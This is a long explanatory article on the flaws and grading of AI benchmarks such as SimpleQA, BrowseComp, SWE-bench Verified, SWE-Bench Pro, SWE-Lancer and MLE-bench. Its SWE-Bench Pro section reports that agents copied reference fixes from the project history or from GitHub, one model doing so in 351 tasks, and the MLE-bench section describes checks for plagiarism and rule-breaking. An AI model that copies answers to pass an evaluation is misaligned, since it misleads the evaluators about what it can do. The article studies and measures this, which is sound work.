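In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers, an uneven mix of topics and many near-duplicate questions. For example, 119 questions ask for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and seven ask for particular episodes of *South Park*. They suspect that the trainers' incentives encouraged this repetition. Almost a third of the answers are dates, so a model that is poor at dates loses a lot of points. Near-duplicates also make scores less precise than the number of questions suggests, because a model that knows one Colombian founding date may well know others from the same source.

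Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps and tracked how the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed:

| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
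| Resolve conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Resolving the conflicts removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, far above the 3% that OpenAI estimated were faulty. The two figures are not directly comparable because Haas and colleagues, when choosing among related questions, preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. Good models will "fail" a question if its reference answer is wrong, so this preference probably raised the share of faulty questions. The true rate for the original set could lie anywhere between the two figures.

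They also changed the instructions for the model grader. For example, one original reference answer gives the number of UN volunteers who served in 2019 as 8,282. The old grader rejected a reply of 8,333, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The new grader also ignores extra information that is irrelevant to the question. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted instead of incorrect.

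The average score hardly changed, because removing faulty questions made the test easier and removing easy ones made it harder. But GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o's score fell at least partly because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both versions.

The revised set still has the problem of how to weigh errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and was right on 55.9% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and was right on 54.1% of those. Their F-scores are 55.6 and 28.3. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost more than about 1.3, Claude Opus 4 would rank higher. But it received no instructions about penalties and might have answered differently with them.

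The questions also remain deliberately obscure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a later test, FACTS Parametric, that starts from questions that have interested many users and requires Wikipedia to support every answer. A failure on that test is easier to interpret because the model's training data probably included the fact.

### BrowseComp's backward questions

SimpleQA is easy for models that can use a search engine. Haas and colleagues report almost perfect scores on their version when models have tools, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that even GPT-4o with browsing had saturated the original. OpenAI therefore needed harder questions to test browsing.

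The trainers wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions backwards, starting from a fact and describing it through several characteristics, each shared by many other people or things. For example, a trainer might pick a forgotten television series and describe it by its decade, its number of episodes and the later career of one actor. Someone who knows the title can check these clues in a few minutes, but finding the title from the clues alone may require looking through hundreds of series.

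According to InfoQ, the trainers tested each question to confirm that none of GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve it. They also ran five Google searches to check that the answer was not on the first page of results, and aimed for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes.

OpenAI also had people attempt 1,255 of the questions, with a two-hour limit on each. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that they solved 29.2%, and that 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer. People therefore gave the reference answer to only about a quarter of the questions. This shows how much persistence the questions require, but participants could give up, and two hours is a short time to search through hundreds of pages.

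At release, Deep Research, a product that searches the web over many steps, solved 51.5% of the questions. The reasoning model o1 solved nearly 10% without browsing, which shows that some questions can be answered from memory and reasoning alone. A personal blog post titled *BrowseComp* gives 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing. The post is a weak source, but the figure fits the design, since trainers had rejected questions that GPT-4o or o1 could solve. One likely reason o1 still solved nearly 10% is that a model's replies vary, so it can solve a question it failed on an earlier attempt.

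### Why nobody can guarantee a single answer

A single short answer lets the grader compare a reply with the reference answer without reading any web pages. However, the backward method only shows that the reference answer fits the clues. To prove that no other answer fits, the trainer would have to check every other candidate, and the question is hard because checking them all is difficult.

Extra clues reduce the risk of a second valid answer but do not remove it. Suppose a question describes one person among a million, using five independent clues that each fit one person in 20. The expected number of other people who fit all five is 1,000,000 / 20⁵, or about 0.3, which gives a 27% chance of at least one other valid answer. A sixth such clue would cut the chance to under 2%. Real clues are often correlated (people in the same profession often attended the same universities, for example),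 so other valid answers are more likely than this calculation suggests. An agent that gave one of them would receive no credit, even if it had verified every clue.

The human results give a rough idea of how common this could be. People's solutions differed from the reference answer in 13.6% of cases, which could be due to their own mistakes, errors in the reference answers or other valid answers. Recent models match the reference answer on over 90% of all questions. If they found those answers by searching, without coming across leaked copies, most of the mismatches were probably human mistakes.

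### Tests with a fixed collection of documents

The live web also makes scores harder to compare. Pages change and disappear, and search engines' rankings change from month to month. Two agents may therefore score differently because they used different search engines, or the same one on different dates.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. OpenAI had published questions and answers but not the pages that support them, so Chen and colleagues gave each pair to OpenAI's o3 and had it search for evidence. They dropped 124 pairs because o3 produced no usable evidence and another 137 because at least one of the pages could not be retrieved. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 for evidence supporting every clue, and accepted 830. To make the search difficult, the team added pages that Google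 returned for parts of each question but that did not contain the evidence.

With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool and keep the model the same. They compared BM25, a traditional method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that matches texts by meaning:

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
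| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

The better search tool more than doubled the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so almost all of the difficulty for this model was in finding the evidence. A BrowseComp score on the live web therefore measures a model and its search engine together.

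The fixed version has its own biases. It includes only questions for which either o3, when given the answer, or a student could find evidence, so its scores are not comparable with those on the full 1,266 questions. The students confirmed that the reference answer fits but did not look for other answers that also fit. A fixed collection at least limits where such answers could appear, and it prevents agents from finding copies of the reference answers elsewhere on the web.

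A collection built around the questions may also be too easy to search. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding documents until the collection held 9.8 million, almost 100 times the original number. They concluded that the comparison between search tools still held, but they ran the full test with only two weak agents. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, the advantage of the neural search tool shrank from about seven points to under two. *CORE* (2026) describes a later version with 232 questions and about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles from a November 2023 snapshot. Another later version applies the BrowseComp-Plus questions to a 553-million-document release of ClimbMix, a web collection that its makers assembled without regard to the benchmark.

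### More computation and repeated attempts

Chen and colleagues also tested how reasoning effort affects accuracy by running OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort with the neural search tool. The larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, scored 24.9% at low effort with 2.2 searches per question, 37.6% at medium effort with 9.6, and 42.9% at high effort with 18.4. Going from medium to high effort almost doubled the searches and added about five points. The smaller model, with about 20 billion parameters, rose from 13.4% at low effort to 34.6% at high effort, above the larger model's low-effort score. Effort affects the length of the model's reasoning as well as the number of searches, so these results do not show how much the searches alone contributed.

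Repeated attempts should also help, because BrowseComp answers are easy to check. If an agent solves a question with probability q on each of k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.3, five attempts give an 83% chance. The agent still has to pick the right answer from its five candidates, which it can try to do by checking each against the clues. In practice the gain is smaller, because an agent tends to miss the same hard questions every time. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a table of published scores from May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% alone and 88.5% in a multi-agent setup. According to the table, the listed systems had different budgets for attempts.

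*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that the full BrowseComp benchmark costs too much for many academic groups and proposes a subset of 120 questions, with 60 for development and 60 for validation. A test of 60 questions can show large improvements in an agent, but it is too small to rank agents with similar scores.

### Whether the tests still separate leading models

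BrowseComp no longer separates the very best models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 90%, the standard error on 1,266 questions is about 0.8 points, so the 1.1-point gap between first and third could easily be chance. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.4%, a gap that chance would not readily explain but differences in search tools and effort could. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, so readers can't tell how much computation each result took. The share of questions with a faulty or non-unique reference answer is unknown, so a better agent may be able to gain little of the remaining 8.5%.

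SimpleQA has held up better as a test of memory. In the September 2025 comparison by Haas and colleagues, models without tools scored between 11.1 and 55.6 on the revised set, so the test separated strong models from weak ones and left plenty of room for higher scores. With 1,000 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.3-point lead over GPT-5 is suggestive, but GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over o3 is too small to be meaningful. The comparison predates the models of 2026, and OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes BrowseComp but not SimpleQA.

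## Code checked by running tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer

In benchmarks that grade code by running it, a bad test causes the same problem as a wrong reference answer in SimpleQA. It can fail a correct repair by requiring something that the task description leaves out, or pass a faulty one by checking too little. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests, and abandoned it 18 months later partly because too many remained.

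### One task, from bug report to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that added or changed tests. After they checked that the tests would run, 2,294 tasks remained.

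For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix. It has to edit the code without access to the tests or the gold patch, the human-written change that originally fixed the problem. The average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code, but the average gold patch changes only 33 lines, so a large part of the work is finding where to make the change.

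In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The grader runs two sets of tests on the model's edited code:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. Here, the test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1).
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They catch a repair that breaks something else, and the median task has 51 of them.

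The model resolves a task only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Its crude scaffold used a search program to pick files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch from those files. Later scaffolds let the model search the repository, edit files and run code. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

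### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards before deployment. The benchmark was one measure of how well a model can work on its own. Unfair tests are a safety problem here because they make a model look less capable than it is.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. A model could repair the function and still fail the test, which requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the project's developers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

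With the help of the benchmark's original authors, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how vague the issue was and one for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. They could also report other major problems. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one reviewer had rated 2 or 3 on either scale.

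The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the total. It chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would need more than an hour of work and picking the rest at random.

GPT-4o's score with Agentless, the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of that rise could reflect easier tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as estimated by the reviewers. One would expect this if the filter had removed impossible tasks from every band.

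The two scores also show that the filter removed some fair tasks. If GPT-4o had solved none of the dropped tasks, its 16% overall score would mean that it solved about 50% of the 31.7% of tasks that OpenAI kept. It solved 33.2% of them, which implies that it also solved roughly 8% of the dropped tasks. OpenAI describes the filter as probably overzealous.

The remaining tasks were mostly small repairs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI (Brand and Denain, 2025), reports that the developers expected 39% of the tasks to take under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. The time estimates may be optimistic. Engineers who attempted four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can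 do, needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown could have meant that models were struggling with the hardest tasks or that the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

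OpenAI published the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| All material flaws | 59.4% | 82 |

A test is too narrow when it accepts only one way of writing the solution. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user wants its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the test file imports that function by name. If a model solves the problem without using that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run.

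A test is too wide when it checks for things the task never asked for. One SymPy task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The model receives an issue that describes only one fault, which is that the function sometimes misses the root zero. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others in the same function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

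Three reviewers checked each task and any one of them could have removed it, but 82 such tasks still passed. To notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer needs a correct solution that fails it, and in 2024 the reviewers had to imagine one. By 2026 OpenAI had 64 attempts per task from a strong model, and a reasonable attempt that fails shows what is wrong with the test.

### What a score above 84% can mean

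The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

Models have probably passed that mark. *SWE Bench*, a page of personal notes and so a weak source, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 94%, which would be 470 tasks. At that score, the model must have solved at least 52 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI considers flawed, even if it solved all 418 others.

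This is possible because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. A model that knows a project's habits may guess the function name that a test expects. It may also remember the original fix from its training data, which OpenAI suspected when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Above 84%, every additional task a model solves requires it to match an unstated detail, which is at best a very indirect sign of programming skill. Scores below 84% are also affected, since a model at 80% may have solved some flawed tasks and failed some sound ones.

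The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them, and faulty tasks are bound to be more common in such a group. Applying the rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 flawed tasks. That is implausible because o3 reliably solved the other 362, so their tests can't be rejecting most correct solutions. Those tests could still be too weak, but the audit did not check for that. The figure of 82 is best read as the minimum number of tasks with any kind of flaw and a fair estimate of the number that seriously obstruct a good model.

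### Independent estimates

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, a lower figure than OpenAI's. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, which is 6% of the benchmark. Their range also allows for faults in tasks that only one or two submissions had solved.

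The different samples don't explain the gap. Brand and Denain reviewed tasks that all five leading systems had failed, where faults should be most concentrated, yet they judged only 35% invalid, compared with OpenAI's 59.4%. With only 40 tasks, their rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 50%, which is still below OpenAI's. The reviewers must have applied different standards or found different things, even though Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound. OpenAI's review was more thorough, with at least six engineers per task and a second check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the earlier estimate of 5–10%.

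A later study supports the higher figure. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and the tests for all 500 tasks. It counted a task as overspecified if both models judged that some reasonable correct solution would fail the tests. On tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%.

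The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Counting those patches as correct would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, because loosened tests also accept bad patches. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

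Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and every submission changed rank. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than projects apply to their own code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches that had passed, and would not have merged many of them. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks, and the finding may not hold for Django, which METR did not cover.

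SWE-bench's creators disagreed with OpenAI about how much scores could still improve. According to Latent Space, a technology newsletter and podcast, they thought the benchmark would not be saturated until scores reached 87–95%, which would mean 25 to 65 tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI nonetheless stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

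### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Its tasks take the same form but are much larger. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) reports that the average gold patch changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. Of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are in a held-out set that Scale AI keeps private, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups.

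Deng and colleagues knew that tests taken from pull requests could be too narrow, so they had people rewrite each issue, add a list of requirements and, where relevant, name the functions the tests would call. In their experiments, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% with the rewritten issue alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of that drop must come from losing useful guidance, but Deng and colleagues attribute it mainly to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. The benchmark's fairness therefore depended on whether the people writing the requirements had noticed every detail the tests would check.

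In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* presented an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the repository and ran the tests several times before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

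There were four kinds of fault: tests that required unstated implementation details, prompts that left out requirements, tests that covered too little of the requested feature, and prompts that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the book catalogue Open Library in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

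Neither group of reviewers examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures omit any faults the filter missed. The engineers formed their own judgment first but could then consult the automated analysis, so they were not fully independent of it.

The best score is again higher than it could be if the broken tasks were impossible to pass. The best model had reached 80.3% on the public set, or about 587 tasks, but without the 249 broken tasks the maximum would be 482. At least 105 of the broken tasks must therefore have been passable. The engineers chose insufficient test coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks, which an incomplete solution can pass. That leaves at least 36 passes that weak tests don't explain.

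Copying is one likely explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents with ordinary command-line access could find the fix in the project's recorded history or download it from GitHub. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 for this reason.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. This time OpenAI named no replacement, but called for benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, rather than assembled from old pull requests.

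Outside audits also found that the faults were common. The coding-data company Datacurve took 30 of the tasks at random and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. The sample was small, and Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu have no such product, and their two judges flagged 258 of the 731 tasks, or 35%, for overspecified tests alone. However, they had no tasks from this benchmark that were known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the judges raised false alarms on it.

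### Scale AI's revision

In October 2026 Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a corrected version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, mention OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it, but they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89, or 66% in total.

That total can't be compared directly with OpenAI's error rate, because in 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to the files that run the grading, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when it needed only a few tests. The faults closest to OpenAI's four kinds are unstated requirements (141 tasks), contradictions between instructions and tests (15) and insufficient tests (34). These add up to 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents. The two teams may not have picked out the same tasks, but the similar totals make it less likely that OpenAI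 exaggerated.

When repairing tasks, Dan and colleagues never changed a hidden test to match an instruction. If a test checked something unstated, they added it to the instruction, and if the test was wrong, they discarded the task. After each repair that came out of their audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text. One task involved a program that scans for installed Macintosh applications. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they compared solved the task, which none of the earlier setups had solved.

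Dan and colleagues also blocked the ways models could copy solutions. During the revision, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%. Flaws in the benchmark apparently caused most of the best models' failures on the original version. But the revision process could favour some models. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks partly by studying the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to repair a task that unfairly caused one of those models to fail than one that did the same to Gemini. This part of the audit flagged only 54 tasks, which limits the effect. The corrected benchmark can still rank weaker models, but it is saturated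 at the top, with Opus 5 failing only four tasks.

### SWE-Lancer's tests and prices

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use tests that programmers wrote to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI's own coding benchmark, SWE-Lancer, checks the finished product instead. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*) collected its tasks from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where clients had paid a total of $1 million for them. According to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, there are 1,488 tasks. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature.

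In the engineering tasks, the model writes code, and end-to-end tests check whether it works. Such a test operates the whole application as a user would. To check a repaired payment form, for example, it might open the page, enter an amount, press the button and look for a confirmation. The test doesn't depend on the names of the functions behind the button, so it avoids the fault in the Pylint task. But a test could still look for a button label that the task never specified. Experienced engineers verified the tests three times.

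In the manager tasks, the model reads several freelancers' proposals for the same job and chooses one. It passes if its choice matches that of the manager the client originally hired. This is closer to a multiple-choice question than to a coding test, so with four proposals, a random guess would succeed a quarter of the time. The model also fails if it chooses a different proposal that would have worked equally well.

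A model's score is the money it would have earned. If task i paid vᵢ dollars, and sᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

earnings = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ

A model's share of the earnings on SWE-Lancer is the total price of the tasks it solves divided by the total price of all the tasks. When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, earning just over 40% of the $1 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. Miserendino and colleagues concluded that the leading models could not solve most of the tasks.

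SWE-Lancer weights each task by the price paid for the original job, which was set independently of the benchmark. A model that can do only small repairs will therefore earn little however many it completes, whereas SWE-bench Verified counts a five-line fix as much as a four-hour job. Dollars are also easier for a non-programmer to interpret than a percentage of GitHub issues resolved.

Weighting tasks by payout makes the score noisier. The $32,000 task is worth 3.2% of the total, as much as 640 of the $50 fixes. If every task counted equally, it would be worth 0.07%. Two models of equal ability could therefore score more than three points apart because one happened to solve that task.

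The price of a job is also a poor guide to what a model could earn. A freelancer has to compete for the work, ask the client about unclear requests, and respond if the client is unhappy. SWE-Lancer's tasks begin after someone has won the job and end when the tests run. The total leaves out the cost of running the model and having a person check its work, which could exceed $50 for a small fix. It also combines two kinds of work, so a model can be credited for choosing a proposal that it could not have carried out. Finally, the prices are what clients paid people. If models could do these jobs cheaply, clients would stop paying that much, so a model that "earned" $400,000 on the benchmark would make less than that on Upwork.

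OpenAI released a public subset, SWE-Lancer Diamond, with the software to run it, and kept the remaining tasks private. In July 2025 it updated the data set to remove the need for an internet connection, which had been a main cause of variation between runs. Scores from before the update, including the 40% from the original release, are not directly comparable with later ones.

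## Machine-learning work: MLE-bench and PaperBench

MLE-bench and PaperBench test the kind of work that goes into building AI systems, while SWE-Lancer tests paid work on ordinary software. In MLE-bench, an agent (a model that uses tools to complete tasks) attempts past machine-learning competitions. In PaperBench, it tries to reproduce the experiments in a published research paper.

OpenAI intended both tests to measure model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework. A model that can do a machine-learning engineer's job could help improve the code that trains its successors. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warn in *MLE-bench* that such agents could improve leading models much faster than human researchers do, before anyone has worked out how to secure and control the results. They also see benefits, including faster research on AI safety. They released the benchmark partly so that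 outsiders could see how close AI developers were to this kind of automation.

### From a competition to a medal

The website Kaggle hosts competitions in which teams build models to make predictions from data. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, excluded the less carefully vetted ones run by Kaggle's community, and screened the other 586 by hand. They wanted clearly described problems that required current machine-learning skills and that they could grade on their own computers. They chose 75, which had offered a total of $1.9 million in prizes. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting model training. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

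In one competition, the task is to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. The agent receives a description of the problem and a set of atom pairs with known answers. It writes code, trains a model on these pairs, uses the model to predict the answers for a separate test set, and saves the predictions in a table. The agent may not fill in the table from its own knowledge. The grader then calculates

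score = (log e₁ + log e₂ + … + log e_T) / T

where e₁ to e_T are the average errors on the T types of interaction. A lower score is better, and because of the logarithms, a 1% cut in the error counts equally for every type.

Kaggle often keeps its test-set answers private even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. To check that the old and new test sets were similar, they compared the scores that the competition's example submission received on each. Some of the new sets are so small that luck can play a large part in the results. The test set for a competition on kidney images has three samples, and the one for a competition on reading ancient scrolls has a single sample.

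The grader compares the agent's score with a saved copy of the competition's final leaderboard to find where the agent would have ranked. It then applies Kaggle's rules for medals, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
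| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

With 2,000 teams, for example, an agent would need to finish in the top 200 for bronze, the top 100 for silver and the top 14 for gold. The main MLE-bench score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any colour. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had won medals in as many Kaggle competitions as MLE-bench includes.

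### Results at release

Each agent had 24 hours per competition and a computer with one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train models. Chan and colleagues tried three scaffolds with GPT-4o, then ran other models with the best one:

| Scaffold | Model | Valid submission (%) | Better than the median team (%) | Any medal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8 | 29.4 | 16.9 |
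| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1 | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o won medals about ten times as often with the AIDE scaffold as with MLAB. AIDE is designed for Kaggle competitions. It explores a branching set of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model to improve them until time runs out. Agents using OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. Many failures had little to do with machine learning. Agents ran commands that used up the computer's memory, or submitted invalid files without using the format checker OpenAI provided.

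More attempts also helped. Chan and colleagues ran each agent many times and estimated the chance of winning at least one medal in k attempts. If c of n runs on a competition won a medal, that chance is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if 4 of 16 runs won a medal, a random choice of eight runs would include at least one winner 96% of the time. Averaged over all the competitions, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

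If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight attempts would have produced one in about 77% of them. The actual figure was less than half that, so the agent must have won repeatedly in some competitions and almost never in others. It won no medals in object detection, image segmentation or forecasting. As with repeated attempts on BrowseComp, the agent would still have to pick out its best attempt.

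Extra time brought smaller gains. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first few hours, and its score rose from 8.7% after 24 hours to 11.8% after 100. It scored about the same with no GPU, one GPU or two. Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read.

### Checks for plagiarism and memorised solutions

Winning solutions to Kaggle competitions are often public, so an agent could copy one from the web or remember one from training. Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a program that detects plagiarism in code, to compare every medal-winning submission with up to 50 leading public solutions to the same competition. None reached the 60% similarity that would have triggered a review. They also had GPT-4o mini search the agents' logs for broken rules. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's winning runs for writing predictions by hand, but people checked these and found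 they were all false alarms.

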